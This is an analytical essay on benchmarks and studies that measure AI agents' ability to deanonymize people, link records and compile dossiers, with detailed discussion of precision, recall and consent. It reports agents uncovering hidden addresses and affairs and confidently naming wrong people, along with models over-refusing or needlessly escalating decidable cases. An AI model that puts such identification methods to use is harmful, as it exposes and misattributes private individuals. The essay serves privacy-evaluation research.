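InferLink, the benchmark by Ko and colleagues, gives an agent two invented tables with ten records each. Exactly one person appears in both. The tables share five columns. Three hold broad facts that make the records comparable, and two hold rarer details that sharply narrow the possible matches. Each table also has columns of its own. The agent needs no web search.

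The benchmark varies three factors. One is the type of clue that the tables share: personal habits, such as how often a customer asks for refunds; times and places, such as entries to a restricted area; or a mixture. Another is the framing of the task, which is either ordinary data analysis or an open request to find a person. The last is what the user already knows, since the request may name a target or ask for anyone who appears in both tables. Twenty pairs of tables for each type of clue, reused under three kinds of request, make 180 cases. These are the shares in which each model identified the right person at any point in the conversation:

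| Request | Shared clues | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary analysis | Habits | 45% | 15% | 80% |
| Ordinary analysis | Times and places | 25% | 25% | 70% |
| Ordinary analysis | Both | 50% | 0% | 80% |
| Find anyone in both tables | Habits | 65% | 80% | 90% |
| Find anyone in both tables | Times and places | 40% | 90% | 85% |
| Find anyone in both tables | Both | 40% | 85% | 100% |
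| Find a named target | Habits | 75% | 95% | 100% |
| Find a named target | Times and places | 60% | 65% | 95% |
| Find a named target | Both | 80% | 95% | 100% |

The tables are identical under all three requests, so any difference in the results comes from the request. GPT-5 linked the records in 13% of cases during ordinary analysis, when it wasn't asked to, and in 85% when the user asked for anyone who appeared in both tables. The second figure is closer to what GPT-5 can do. An evaluator who had run only the ordinary task would have concluded that GPT-5 was much worse at linking people than o4-mini.

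With 20 cases in each cell, a single case moves a result by five percentage points, so small differences mean little. With times and places, GPT-5 succeeded in 18 cases without a named target and 13 with one, although naming a target ought to make the task easier. The drop may be chance, or GPT-5 may have refused more often when the request singled somebody out. An instruction to protect privacy had a much larger effect. It cut Claude 4.5's linkage rate for named targets from 98% to 3%, but it also cut the rate at which the model completed its assigned task from 99% to 45%.

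Ko and colleagues acknowledge that InferLink leaves out near-duplicates, people similar enough to be mistaken for one another. Two rare details are usually enough to pick one record out of ten, but a real customer database may contain several people who share both.

The households in ProfileFoundry supply such people. In a pilot called MatchDesk, Selvam and Ghosh showed three models a customer's file and an alert about someone who might be the same person. Each model had to declare a match, reject it or pass the case to a human. Some of the wrong candidates were relatives with the same surname and address. When the evidence was complete, the models were right in 95% to 100% of cases in the main tests.

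The researchers then shortened some of the histories until the records shown were not enough to decide the case, although they still knew the answer. In these 160 cases, the right response was to pass the case on. Grok 4.3 did so 98% of the time, GPT-5.4 92.5% and Kimi K2.6 only 61%, with Kimi declaring a match in another 38%. But a model that always passed the case on would score 100%, so Selvam and Ghosh added 40 cases with incomplete histories that still contained enough to decide. GPT-5.4 unnecessarily passed 80% of these on, Grok 37.5% and Kimi none.

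With real accounts, an evaluator who withholds a link knows who the person is, but not whether the remaining posts are enough to justify naming them. In MatchDesk, the evaluator controls the evidence and can label a case as undecidable. That label still rests on a judgment, because Selvam and Ghosh wrote the rules for how much evidence is enough. GPT-5.4 may have applied a stricter standard of proof than theirs, which would be preferable in some uses.

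### Real people in invented interviews

None of these fictional people can be found on the web. Wen and Li (2026), in *AGENTDOXX*, therefore kept the people real and invented only what they say. They built 822 interview transcripts in four stages:

1. They collected people who had introduced themselves on r/IAmA, a Reddit forum where users say who they are and invite questions.
2. They downloaded the web pages that these people had linked to and kept the 822 people with at least one usable page.
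3. A language model went through each person's pages and listed attributes, from named employers and projects to broader descriptions of their work.
4. GPT-5.4-mini used the list to write an interview about how the person uses AI at work. Eight questions, drawn from a set of real interviews, were the same for everyone, though their wording changed with the answers.

Lermen and colleagues deleted details from real people's writing, whereas here the model writing the interview had to avoid direct identifiers from the start, for instance by describing an employer as a hospital or a big technology company. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini then checked every transcript for exposed identifiers, contradictions with the source list and a wrong occupation, and a person reviewed each transcript that either model flagged.

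The reviewers decided what to remove based partly on the speaker's connection to it. They removed a company's name if the speaker had founded it, but could leave it in if the speaker only worked there. They removed a film's title if the speaker had directed it. They also removed all names of people, including collaborators, whom Lermen and colleagues had left in.

Wen and Li had a language model compare the finished transcripts with the source lists. It classified 30.8% of the attributes as stated openly, 21.6% as conveyed indirectly, and 47.6% as absent. The answer to the first question contained nearly half of the attributes that appeared.

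Of the 15 configurations tested, each a model with particular settings, the best five named the right person in 47.0% to 48.3% of transcripts, or about 390 of the 822. The agents could not see search results from r/IAmA, where they might have found the person's introduction.

Three features of the test probably make this figure higher than it would be for ordinary interviewees. All the subjects had publicized themselves, and Wen and Li warn against reading the result as an estimate for the population. The clues also came from public web pages, so nearly every true detail in a transcript had a matching page, whereas real interviewees mention many things that aren't online. Finally, a model could give several names, and its answer counted as correct if any of them was right.

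The rule for comparing names was loose as well. It accepted any name whose spelling scored at least 0.80 on a standard similarity scale, so "John Simmons" would pass for "John Smith". This probably added few false successes, since a wrongly identified person will rarely have such a similar name, but it shows that evaluators need a rule for recognising the correct answer even when they already know it.

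When Wen and Li counted only the names that a model had marked as high or very high confidence, precision for the six strongest configurations with search rose from 18–45% to 89–97%.

### Nobody to find, or somebody to expose

A test of open web search needs a real person, because a search would find nothing about a fictional one. But testing on a real person means practicing how to unmask them, and it produces transcripts labeled with the person's identity. Wen and Li chose people who had volunteered their identities, but these people had not volunteered to have interviews written in their names. The researchers caution against treating the generated answers as the subjects' own views, and they have released neither the transcripts nor the labels. They plan a hosted service with controlled access. Until it exists, other researchers can't check the redactions or rerun the test, as they can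 with SynthPAI.

Another problem with real people is that a model may have read about them during training. Some of the models recognised a share of the subjects without searching. *SynthWorlds* (2025) measures this kind of advantage using two sets of documents with the same structure, one about real people and places and the other with invented names in their place. A model's score on the real version minus its score on the invented version is the contribution of what it already knew. Wholly fictional people don't require this correction, which is one of the main reasons to use them.

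An evaluator can also invent the web that an agent searches. For *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) generated 15,476 articles on 77 fictional websites and built a search engine for them. They asked GPT-5 each question four times without access to the articles and discarded any question it answered correctly at least twice, so that agents had to rely on what they found. Because they controlled the whole web, they could change one thing and measure its effect. When they placed a single false article at the top of the first search results, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%.

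Their benchmark tests whether agents can judge sources and doesn't ask them to identify anyone. But other researchers have already built populations for such places. *SentinelBench* (2026) has 100 fictional people who keep the same identity across ten simulated applications, including versions of a professional network and a social media site. It tests agents that monitor applications over long periods. A similar population spread over a synthetic web would let an evaluator test the whole search for a person without exposing any real people.

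Such a test would probably still be too easy. In the AgentDoxx experiments, the hard part was getting the subject's name to appear in a search result. Even the best configuration retrieved the name for only 53.3% of transcripts, but once it appeared, the agents identified the person in 91.2% of cases. On a web of 77 sites, an agent can look through a large share of the pages, which removes most of the difficulty. Shah and Ozgur describe their own environment as a complement to tests on the real web, not a replacement, and that seems right here too.

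Evaluators can use fictional people on the real web to measure how often an agent wrongly names a stranger, because any name it returns for someone who doesn't exist is wrong. This only works if the invented person doesn't match a real one. Selvam and Ghosh compared their 100,000 profiles with about 684,000 notable people in Wikidata, a public database, and found 342 apparent matches on name and either birth year or birthplace. Errors in the filter they used would account for only about 20 of these. They could not run the same check for people who aren't notable, because no suitable register exists and creating one would itself threaten privacy.

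### What a realism check can establish

Researchers who invent text usually ask people whether they can tell it from real text. Wen and Li mixed 50 of their invented transcripts with 50 real interviews and had three people judge each one. Yukhymenko and colleagues did the same with 500 invented and 500 real Reddit comments, each judged by two people.

| Material | Judgments | Real items judged real | Invented items judged real | Overall accuracy |
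|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthPAI comments | 2,000 | 83.0% | 79.2% | 51.9% |
| AgentDoxx transcripts | 300 | 68.7% | 70.0% | 49.3% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the judges could hardly tell the difference in either study. This matters because an agent that recognised a transcript as artificial might treat it differently. But the AgentDoxx judges saw only ten transcripts each, and the judges in both studies called most of what they saw real. Half of the SynthPAI comments are 69 characters or shorter, which leaves little to judge. The result also doesn't show whether a language model could tell the difference.

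People judging one item at a time cannot see that an invented user has written far fewer posts than a real one would have, or that all 822 interviews have exactly eight rounds. Style is also easy to adjust separately from content. The instructions to GPT-5.4-mini asked for filler words such as "honestly", answers of uneven length and no dashes, which all make a transcript more convincing without changing how identifiable the speaker is.

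The amount of identifying detail affects the score far more, and a judge can't know how much there should be. Suppose a biologist tells the interviewer that she studies seabirds, spends her summers in the field and uses AI to tidy up grant applications. That description fits thousands of people. If she adds that she used to be a lawyer, has counted the birds on one small island since 2009 and presents a programme on local radio, it probably fits only one. Both versions read naturally and would pass the realism check, but a test built from profiles like the first would suggest that agents are nearly harmless, while one built from profiles like the second would suggest that they can find almost anyone.

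To choose between them, an evaluator would need to know how much real interviewees reveal. Wen and Li's figure of 47.6% doesn't measure this, because it comes from comparing each transcript with a list taken from the person's web pages, and no such list exists for the real interviews. They instructed the model to work in as many attributes as it naturally could, so their speakers may reveal more than most people do. They could verify a match for only 3.4% of the 1,250 real interviews, although they used a different procedure and the participants had not advertised themselves. The agents in SynthPAI probably reveal less than real users do, since they were instructed not to state facts that real users sometimes state outright.

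The subject of a conversation also affects how many clues it contains. On average across all configurations, agents found 51% of the professors in AgentDoxx and 6% of the actors, counting only confident answers. Wen and Li attribute the gap to the public record, where a professor's research area and publications point to one person, while an actor shares film credits with the rest of the cast. But the actors' transcripts also contained only a quarter of the attributes on their lists, compared with 44% for journalists. Actors answering questions about AI at work have little reason to mention old roles, and they might have been much easier to trace from interviews about their careers.

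## Asking the people concerned and checking answers by hand

When the data comes from real people talking about their own lives, an evaluator no longer has to guess how much a speaker would reveal. But somebody still has to confirm the system's answers. The people concerned can do this, which limits the test to those willing to be investigated. Otherwise, an investigator has to judge whether the evidence supports each answer. This works on anyone's data, but the investigator can approve a wrong answer without anyone noticing.

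### Volunteers who agreed to an investigation

Paleka and colleagues had an AI agent act as a private investigator and asked volunteers to judge the results. The agent used only sources that anyone can query online, some of them paid. It started with a volunteer's name and enough detail to rule out namesakes, so it was gathering information about a known person rather than identifying an unknown one. Two press accounts describe the tests in detail: Antipov's *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается* (2026), in Russian, and 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), in Chinese.

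In one test, the agent and three professional investigators answered 88 questions about seven volunteers. The researchers had fixed the questions in advance, and they covered matters such as family, relationships and where the person lived. The investigators could use their usual paid databases and AI tools. Antipov gives these results:

| | Questions answered correctly | Average cost of an investigation |
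|---|---|---|
| Investigators, about four hours | 55% | $284 |
| Agent, small budget | 55% | $16 |
| Agent, larger budget | 78% | $70 |

Paleka and colleagues report an 18-fold saving, from $284 to $16. This applies only to online research, because the investigators couldn't interview witnesses or visit places as they would in an ordinary case. It also compares the two costs at a single level of success, so we don't know what the investigators would have scored with another ten hours.

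The agent found 15 answers that none of the investigators did. Fixing the questions in advance makes its score a kind of recall, since every unanswered question counts against it. But the percentages don't show how often it gave a wrong answer rather than no answer. Seven people is also a very small sample, even with 88 questions, because questions about the same person tend to be similarly difficult. A score of 78% could mean 78% for everybody, or 90% for six people and almost nothing for the seventh.

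The other test came closer to measuring precision. The agent wrote dossiers on about 140 volunteers. The dossiers averaged 12,800 words and 12 photographs, and cost around $100 each. Of the volunteers, 89 read their whole dossier and filled in a questionnaire. They rated its accuracy 8.2 out of 10 on average, and almost 97% found at least one error.

The 97% share of dossiers with an error mostly reflects their length, so the share of false statements is a better measure. A close check of the dossiers on 20 volunteers found that about 3% of the statements were false and another 2% could not be settled, so between 95% and 97% were correct, depending on how many of the unsettled statements were true. At a 3% error rate, if errors fall at random, a dossier needs only about 115 statements to have a 97% chance of containing an error (0.97¹¹⁵ ≈ 0.03). A text of 12,800 words probably contains far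 more statements than that.

Volunteers may have marked a dossier down for one insulting mistake or for missing something important, so the rating of 8.2 doesn't mean that 82% of the statements were right. In one dossier, the agent thought a Facebook page that a family had made for its cat belonged to the volunteer's sister. In another, it wrongly accused the volunteer of exaggerating their achievements, which the volunteer thought could end a career. Each error counts as one false statement. According to 爱范儿, 13% of the false statements the study assessed could have caused serious harm.

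### What the subjects know

Subjects can confirm facts that no web page contains. The agent worked out one volunteer's home address from the family's email domain, and the volunteer commented, "I don't think this is recorded anywhere on the internet." A test based on withheld links could not have scored that finding, because nobody had published the answer and the evaluator would have had no link to withhold.

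This depends on the subject being honest. For another volunteer, the agent put together the dates of two relationships and found that they overlapped. The volunteer confirmed it, writing that it "reveals infidelity I thought was well hidden". Someone else might have marked the same finding as false, and the study would have counted a correct answer as an error. False denials make a system look less accurate than it is, probably especially on the most damaging findings.

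Forgetting can also lead people to accept false statements. Someone reading dozens of pages about themselves may accept a wrong date for a job they left fifteen years ago, particularly if the surrounding details are right. The dossiers also covered parents, partners and other relatives, and a volunteer may never have known whether a statement about an uncle is true.

People don't learn how hard an investigation was by being its subject. Volunteers' median estimate was that their dossier would have taken a person 30 hours, and 12% doubted that a specialist could have produced it at all. 爱范儿 converts the 30 hours to about $2,200 at the investigators' rates, compared with $100 for the agent. That ratio of 22 is close to the 18 from the question test, but it is based on guesses by people who had mostly never investigated anyone, while the 18 comes from work that investigators did and charged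 for. Volunteers are better able to judge what they thought was private, and about 80% said their dossier contained at least one fact they had considered extremely hard to find.

The volunteers also chose to take part. Someone hiding an affair, a debt or a second identity has good reason not to sign up, so the sample probably contains fewer well-kept secrets than the population does. About 50 of the 140 didn't complete the questionnaire, and the published answers can't show why. The average rating is too high if they gave up because the dossier was dull or full of mistakes, but if it upset them, the study underestimates the harm, which 27% of those who answered rated as high.

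爱范儿 also describes a decoy test that avoids some of these problems. The researchers planted a few harmless, reversible falsehoods about one volunteer. An academic paper thanked a girlfriend who didn't exist, a social media profile gave the wrong birth year and hometown, and LinkedIn gave slightly wrong dates for an internship. Any of these that the dossier stated as fact would have been an error, whatever the volunteer remembered or was willing to admit.

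The agent compared sources and wrote in the dossier that the target was engaging in deliberate mild obfuscation. Only the decoy about a girlfriend had any effect, and it just made the agent spend 5% more of its budget on checking. This is encouraging evidence that the agent doesn't simply repeat what it finds, but the researchers tested only one person and a handful of small lies. If the true birth year and hometown were already on several other pages, the decoys had little chance of working. Someone with little information online might have been much easier to disguise.

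### Trying to identify real interviewees

In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which an AI interviewer asked professionals how they used AI: 1,000 with people from the general workforce, 125 with scientists and 125 with creative workers. Anthropic redacted some details before publication. Four research teams have since tried to identify the interviewees, but none had a list of their real identities to check against.

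Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, studied the interviews with the 125 scientists. A language model first picked out the 24 interviews that mentioned a published work. An agent with web search then looked for publications that matched each project, gave each candidate one of five confidence levels, and wrote short reasons for and against it. Seven interviews had a match at the highest level. Li read the transcripts and the publications, compared their methods, timelines and teams, and accepted six of the matches. The seventh interviewee seemed to be describing a project still under review, so there was no publication to compare, although the agent had found earlier papers that may well be by the same group.

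Li's result is usually given as six out of 24, or 25%, but it is 4.8% of all 125 scientists. The six are also publications, not people. A dissertation has a single author, so finding it identifies the speaker, but a paper with six authors leaves six candidates.

Lermen and colleagues ran their own agent on interviews with 33 of the scientists. It named 11 people and abstained on the other 22. The researchers read the transcripts, found details that contradicted two of the names, and counted the other nine as correct. They say they found 50% more matches than Li, which is true of the counts, but the shares of attempted interviews that were matched are nearly the same, at 27% for Lermen and colleagues and 25% for Li. Their precision of 82% (nine out of 11) is also better read as an upper limit than as an estimate, because a wrong name is only counted as wrong if something in the transcript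 contradicts it. They say that nobody can fully verify the accuracy of either experiment.

Wen and Li went through all 1,250 interviews. In a first pass, their agent gave a confident answer for 124. It named a person for 61 of these, named a business for three, and found only Anthropic's dataset for the other 60. Repeating the search for those 60 produced 11 more names. Wen and Li then ran the agent up to four times on each of the 72 interviews with a named person, and kept a match if the same name came up in at least three of the four runs, with high confidence in at least two. Only 42 passed. Another procedure, which looked for the speaker's public works instead of asking for a name, added one more, for a total of 43.

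The agent failed to reproduce about four in ten of its confident names when it tried again, which is a good reason not to trust a single run. But repetition only shows that the agent is consistent. If a transcript contains a clue that points to the wrong person, the same model searching the same web can easily name that person four times. Wen and Li call the 43 matches "verified" and explain that the word means only that they passed this procedure. They went on to build AgentDoxx because the identities were not known.

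### Counting confirmed links

Ko and colleagues also searched for the scientists in Anthropic's interviews, and found six. They report this as a "confirmed linkage count" and give no rate, as they do for the AOL search histories. Here are the results that rest on checking by hand or on repeated runs:

| Study | Material | Selection | Matches accepted | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li | Scientists' interviews | 24 that mentioned a publication | 6 | Reading transcript and publication |
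| Lermen and colleagues | Scientists' interviews | 33 that discussed past research | 9 | Looking for contradictions |
| Ko and colleagues | Scientists' interviews | The subset of 125 scientists | 6 | Several clues plus public evidence |
| Wen and Li | All interviews | 1,250 | 43 | Same name in repeated runs |
| Ko and colleagues | AOL search histories | 40 with distinctive, repeated searches | 10 | Public evidence that fits the searches |
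| Ko and colleagues | ChatGPT conversations | 30 relevant to privacy | 1 | Membership of a known group |

To turn a count into recall, a researcher would need three more numbers. Suppose c is the number of confirmed matches, f the number of those that are wrong, u the number of correct matches that nobody could confirm, and L the number of people who could have been found at all:

recall = (c − f + u) / L

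For the AOL histories, c is 10 and the other quantities are unknown, so the published result is consistent with both 20% and 100% recall. Recall is 20% if three of the ten confirmed names are wrong, the agent had no unconfirmed successes, and 35 of the people could have been found. It is 100% if all ten are right, the agent also correctly named four people without confirmation, and only those 14 people could have been found.

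L also changes over time, so any rate would need a date. AOL's users typed their searches in 2006, and many pages that could have identified them have probably disappeared since. But Li points out that more of the scientists will become identifiable as their unfinished projects appear in print, and the scientist in the seventh interview may be one of the next.

How Ko and colleagues chose the AOL histories also makes a rate hard to apply elsewhere. They picked the 40 from people with over 200 searches, including some related to a location, after a language model had removed anyone who seemed to have searched for their own name. Removing these people makes sense because an agent that reads a name isn't inferring anything, but their self-searches were also the closest thing in the data to a natural label. An evaluator could instead have deleted only the searches containing the name and used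 the name as the answer. This label would be imperfect, since people also look up friends and namesakes, but it would have allowed a check that didn't depend on the agent's own evidence.

A count is much better evidence that something can happen than of how often it does. One correct match is enough to show that agents can identify people from their search histories. If each of the ten AOL matches had only a 70% chance of being right, and the errors were independent, the chance that all ten were wrong would be about six in a million. Ko and colleagues claim only that their case studies show such identification is possible.

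### Checking a match with the clues that produced it

A manual check can confirm the wrong person if it relies on the same details the agent used to find them. Suppose a search history suggests a dentist in a small town who restores motorcycles and has a daughter at music college. An agent looks online for someone like that and finds one. An investigator then compares this person with the history and sees that the job, the hobby and the daughter all fit. The comparison was almost bound to succeed, because the agent picked the person for those matches. There may be another dentist with the same hobby in the next county, but the search won't find them if nobody has written about their motorcycles.

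This problem is less serious when the clues are specific. Scientific projects are unusually specific, and a publication contains many details that could contradict a wrong match, such as the order of the experiments or the size of the team. Li's six matches are therefore probably more reliable than matches based on someone's town and hobbies. A stricter check would hide part of the evidence from the agent. The agent could search using the first half of an interview, and the investigator could then check the name it found against the second half. None of these studies reports doing that.

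The ChatGPT conversations come closest to having an outside check. Ko and colleagues selected 30 of 1,916 sessions from logs that their own group managed, replaced names, email addresses and file paths with placeholders, and gave all 30 to an agent with web access. The agent named one person, who was among the at most 12 people who could have written the conversations. A random guess would almost never name someone in that group.

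Even so, the check confirms only that the person belonged to the group, not that they wrote the conversations. The researchers didn't know which sessions came from which user. An agent would also have passed if it had worked out the research group from its topic and location, then named the member with the most visible career. With 12 possible authors, the obvious next step would be to ask the person named whether they wrote the conversations, but the paper reports only that the name matched a member of the group.

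Asking is harder with the published interviews. It means showing the transcript to the person the agent named and seeing whether they recognise it. If the agent named the wrong person, this shows someone in the same field what the interviewee said in confidence. If it named the right person, they may deny it because they have just learned that their anonymity failed. Li sent a few matches to Anthropic for verification, but the reply Li describes was about consent and didn't confirm or reject the matches.

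### Consent, bystanders and withheld answers

The volunteers in Paleka and colleagues' study had agreed to an investigation, after an ethics review. Anthropic told Li that the people in its interviews had instead consented to the release of their raw transcripts, and that it had advised them not to share identifying details if they wanted to stay anonymous. Anthropic called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Li replied that participants may reasonably have expected anonymity, because the interviewer's script for the general workforce included a promise that their answers "won't be personally attributed to you". Li asked Anthropic to withdraw the dataset, at least temporarily, and to ask the participants for consent again. By early January 2026, Anthropic had clarified the dataset's description and done nothing further.

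The same ambiguity makes the interviews useful test material. People who expect anonymity speak differently from people who have put their LinkedIn address in a profile, so the transcripts are closer to what a real attacker would work with than any set of profiles whose links were hidden for the test. Lermen and colleagues refused to run their agent on truly pseudonymous Hacker News and Reddit accounts, but they ran it on these interviews, which were already the subject of published research.

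Ethics boards approved the studies by Ko and colleagues and by Wen and Li. Ko and colleagues' approval was for research on existing data, and that kind of review can't provide the consent of people whom nobody has contacted. Even when volunteers consent, their dossiers also expose other people who haven't. Paleka and colleagues' dossiers, for example, include an affair, a missing father and a relative in a psychiatric hospital.

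A wrong match can harm someone who had nothing to do with the data. Some of the scientists criticised their colleagues, admitted to a lack of technical confidence, or described uses of AI that might break a journal's rules. If a researcher published a name, readers would attribute these remarks to that person, and someone wrongly named would have trouble proving they never said anything of the kind. In AgentDoxx, where the answers were known, when agents had the right name in their search results but settled on another answer, they named a specific wrong person 81.6% of the time.

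For these reasons, none of the teams has published its matches. Li also withholds the exact prompts, as do Lermen and colleagues, and Paleka and colleagues have not released their agent. This is the right decision, but it means that anyone who downloads the public interviews and repeats the search can't compare the names they find with those found earlier. Li found six scientists, and so did Ko and colleagues, who say they can't tell whether these are the same six.

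The overlap would be useful to know. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Applied to two searches of the same interviews, the method estimates the number of people who can be found:

estimated total = (matches in search A × matches in search B) / matches in both

If Li's six and Ko and colleagues' six are the same people, the estimate is six. If they share three, it is 12, and if they share only one, it is 36. The method assumes that all the matches are right and that the searches are independent. The searches aren't independent, because an interview that is easy to match is easy for both agents, so the estimate would tend to be too low. But it would give a rough value for L, which no team can get from its own results. The teams would only have to compare the transcript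 numbers of their matches, in private, without exchanging names.

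## From a fixed list of candidates to the open world

Most of the tests described so far take place in a closed world, where each query has its true match in a fixed list of candidates and the system only has to work out which one it is. Every film fan in the Reddit test had a second half among the 9,781 candidates, and every pair of tables in InferLink had one person in common. Someone who comes across an anonymous account usually doesn't know whether its owner appears on any list they have. They are working in an open world, where the true match may be absent and the list of candidates has no fixed limit.

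The open world differs from the closed one in two ways. The number of candidates grows, so each query has more lookalikes, and the share of queries that have a match falls below 100%. Lermen and colleagues call this share π.

The number of candidates and π, the probability that the right person is among them, can vary independently. A firm that compares a photograph of a burglar with photographs of its 200 employees has few candidates, but π is low because the burglar probably doesn't work there. A shop that wants to know which of its ten million customers wrote an unsigned complaint has many candidates and a π close to 1.

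More candidates make the right one harder to find, which lowers recall. A lower π reduces precision, because every query without a match is a chance to name the wrong person. It doesn't affect recall, which only counts queries with a match.

### How precision depends on π

Suppose an evaluator runs M queries with a match and N without one. The system gives TP correct answers. It also names the wrong candidate for F₁ of the queries with a match, and names somebody for F₂ of the queries without one, which is always wrong. Precision is then:

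precision = TP / (TP + F₁ + F₂)

Lermen and colleagues rewrite this using three rates:

- TPR = TP / M, the true positive rate, which is the same as recall
- FMR = F₁ / M, the false match rate, or the share of matchable queries that the system answers wrongly
- FPIR = F₂ / N, the false positive identification rate, or the share of queries without a match for which the system names someone anyway

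Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the total number of queries, M + N, brings in π, which is M / (M + N). TP then becomes π·TPR, F₁ becomes π·FMR, and F₂ becomes (1 − π)·FPIR:

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + π·FMR + (1 − π)·FPIR)

None of the three rates depends on π, so an evaluator can measure them once, on separate sets of queries with and without a match, and calculate the precision for any mixture of the two.

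Take a system with a TPR of 0.45, an FMR of 0.005 and an FPIR of 0.001. These numbers are made up, but the first two are close to what Lermen and colleagues found at 99% precision when they searched for LinkedIn users on Hacker News. Out of a million queries, the system would produce these answers:

| π | Queries with a match | Correct names | Wrong names, match on the list | Wrong names, no match on the list | Precision |
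|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 450,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 98.9% |
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 45,000 | 500 | 900 | 97.0% |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 4,500 | 50 | 990 | 81.2% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 450 | 5 | 999 | 30.9% |

The system is the same in every row. Precision hardly drops when the share of queries with a match falls to one in ten, but at one in a thousand the system names more than two wrong people for every right one. A closed-world test can't reveal this, because at π = 1 the FPIR drops out of the formula. The same effect occurs in screening for rare diseases, where most positive results can be false even if the test is good.

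### Nine percent recall when matches are rare

Lermen and colleagues used their split Reddit histories to estimate how much recall a system must give up to stay precise when matches are rare. From 5,000 queries with a match and 5,000 without one, they calculated the recall that would remain at 90% precision for different values of π, the share of queries that have a match. Recall fell as matches became rarer, but it levelled off at about 9% and stayed there even at π = 0.0001, or one match per 10,000 queries. They conjecture that such systems could still find some of the identifiable people in a crowd where almost nobody is identifiable.

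They did this only for simpler versions of the system, because the final ranking step makes the answer to one query depend on the others, so the formula no longer applies. They also mention that the estimates vary a lot when π is small.

At π = 0.0001, a system with 9% recall needs an FPIR of about one in a million to reach 90% precision. A million queries would include 100 with a match, and the system would find nine of them, so it could name only one wrong person in the entire million. This calculation isn't in their paper.

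The experiment could not measure a rate that low, because with 5,000 queries the lowest FPIR above zero is 0.0002. At that rate, even a system with perfect recall would have a precision of only 33%. The published result is therefore possible only if the system named nobody for any of the 5,000 queries without a match, and the calculation used an FPIR of exactly zero. The last term of the formula then disappears and π cancels out, which is why recall levels off. The same method would give 9% even if only one query in a billion had a match.

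Seeing no false positives in 5,000 queries doesn't mean that the rate is zero. According to a rule of thumb called the rule of three, if something never happens in n trials, its true rate could still be as high as 3/n, with 95% confidence. Here, that is 3/5,000 = 0.0006. Leaving out the FMR, which would lower the result slightly:

precision = (0.0001 × 0.09) / (0.0001 × 0.09 + 0.9999 × 0.0006) ≈ 1.5%

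The experiment is therefore compatible with a precision of either 90% or 1.5%, but the low values are much more plausible. The confidence threshold has to lie just above the highest score of any query without a match to keep as much recall as possible. A new query of the same kind would exceed the highest of 5,000 scores about once in 5,001 times, and at that rate precision is about 4%. A precision of 90% requires a false-positive rate of about one in a million, and only about one experiment in 200 would set a threshold with a true rate that low.

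The 9% recall is probably sound because it is based on about 450 correct answers. But the experiment doesn't support the claim that precision would still be 90% when matches are this rare. At 9% recall and the cautious rate of 0.0006, it supports 90% precision only when π is about 6% or higher.

To show that the FPIR is below one in a million, an evaluator would need about three million queries without a match and no false positives. Such queries are easier to collect than matched pairs because they don't require linked accounts. But the evaluator has to be sure that they have no match. Among three million Reddit users, a few may have a second account among the candidates, and a system that correctly identified it would be scored as making a false positive.

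### Recall in larger pools

Lermen and colleagues studied the number of candidates separately, with a match for every query. For the search from LinkedIn to Hacker News, they drew smaller pools from the full set of about 89,000 accounts and measured recall at 90% precision:

| Candidates | Full system | Similarity search alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.0% | 80.0% |
| 100 | 82.0% | 74.0% |
| 1,000 | 68.3% | 47.6% |
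| 10,000 | 63.2% | 40.3% |
| 30,000 | 59.0% | 35.1% |
| 89,000 | 55.2% | 26.6% |
| 1 million (extrapolated) | 45.1% | 12.1% |
| 10 million (extrapolated) | 36.2% | 0% |
| 100 million (extrapolated) | 27.4% | 0% |

From 1,000 to 89,000 candidates, the full system lost only 13 percentage points. For the larger pools, the researchers fitted a straight line to recall against the logarithm of the number of candidates N:

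recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(N)

By this formula, recall falls by about nine points with every tenfold increase in candidates. They made a similar estimate for the split Reddit histories, based on pools of 100, 1,000 and 10,000, which put recall at about 35% among a million candidates. They had measured 67% with 10,000, so recall would fall by about 16 points per tenfold increase, which suggests that the rate of decline depends heavily on the data. They describe the Reddit estimate as coarse, with large margins of error.

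The line fits the measurements well, but for similarity search alone it gives an impossible recall of −2% at ten million candidates, which the researchers report as zero. The estimates also depend on which pools are included in the fit. The results for the two smallest pools may be the least reliable, because all four are whole percentages, which is consistent with tests of only 10 and 100 queries. Without those pools, the line gives the full system a recall of 49% at a million candidates and 35% at 100 million, instead of 45% and 27%.

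### A scaling law for identification

*A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) derives the shape of the curve from the way clues divide a population. Suppose that date of birth and postcode sort ten people into five groups, with one, one, two, two and four members. A guess within the group of four is right a quarter of the time, so trying to identify all four members produces one success on average. Every other group also produces one success on average, which makes five successes for ten people, or 50%. The success rate is the number of groups divided by the number of people.

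As the population grows, some newcomers have a new combination of clues and form their own group, while others join an existing group and make its members harder to identify. Two parameters describe how this affects the success rate of identification. Entropy is the average amount of information in the clues, and tail complexity measures how much of the population has rare combinations. The success rate stays high for a while and then drops quickly if tail complexity is low, but declines slowly over an enormous range of population sizes if it is high.

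Their law's predictions can differ greatly from a straight-line extrapolation. In one of their examples, a method identifies 99% of people in a population of 100 and 80% in a population of 1,000. For 10,000 people, a straight line through these points, with population on a logarithmic scale, would give 61%, while their law gives about 21%.

Rocher and colleagues tested the law on 476 curves from real and simulated data by fitting it to small populations and comparing its forecasts with the results for larger ones. It nearly always beat the simpler curves they tried. But for methods that use noisy or changing information, which would include any system that reads people's posts, its typical error was 10 percentage points when the population was 10 times larger, 18 points at 100 times and 23 points at 1,000 times. Random guessing had a typical error of 29 points at 1,000 times.

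The estimate of 45% for a million candidates extrapolates elevenfold from 89,000, so it might be off by ten points or so even with a better formula. The estimate of 27% for 100 million extrapolates more than a thousandfold and has almost no value as a forecast. The scaling law also doesn't directly apply to Lermen and colleagues' figures, because it describes systems that always name somebody, whereas their figures are for recall at 90% precision, which allows a system to abstain.

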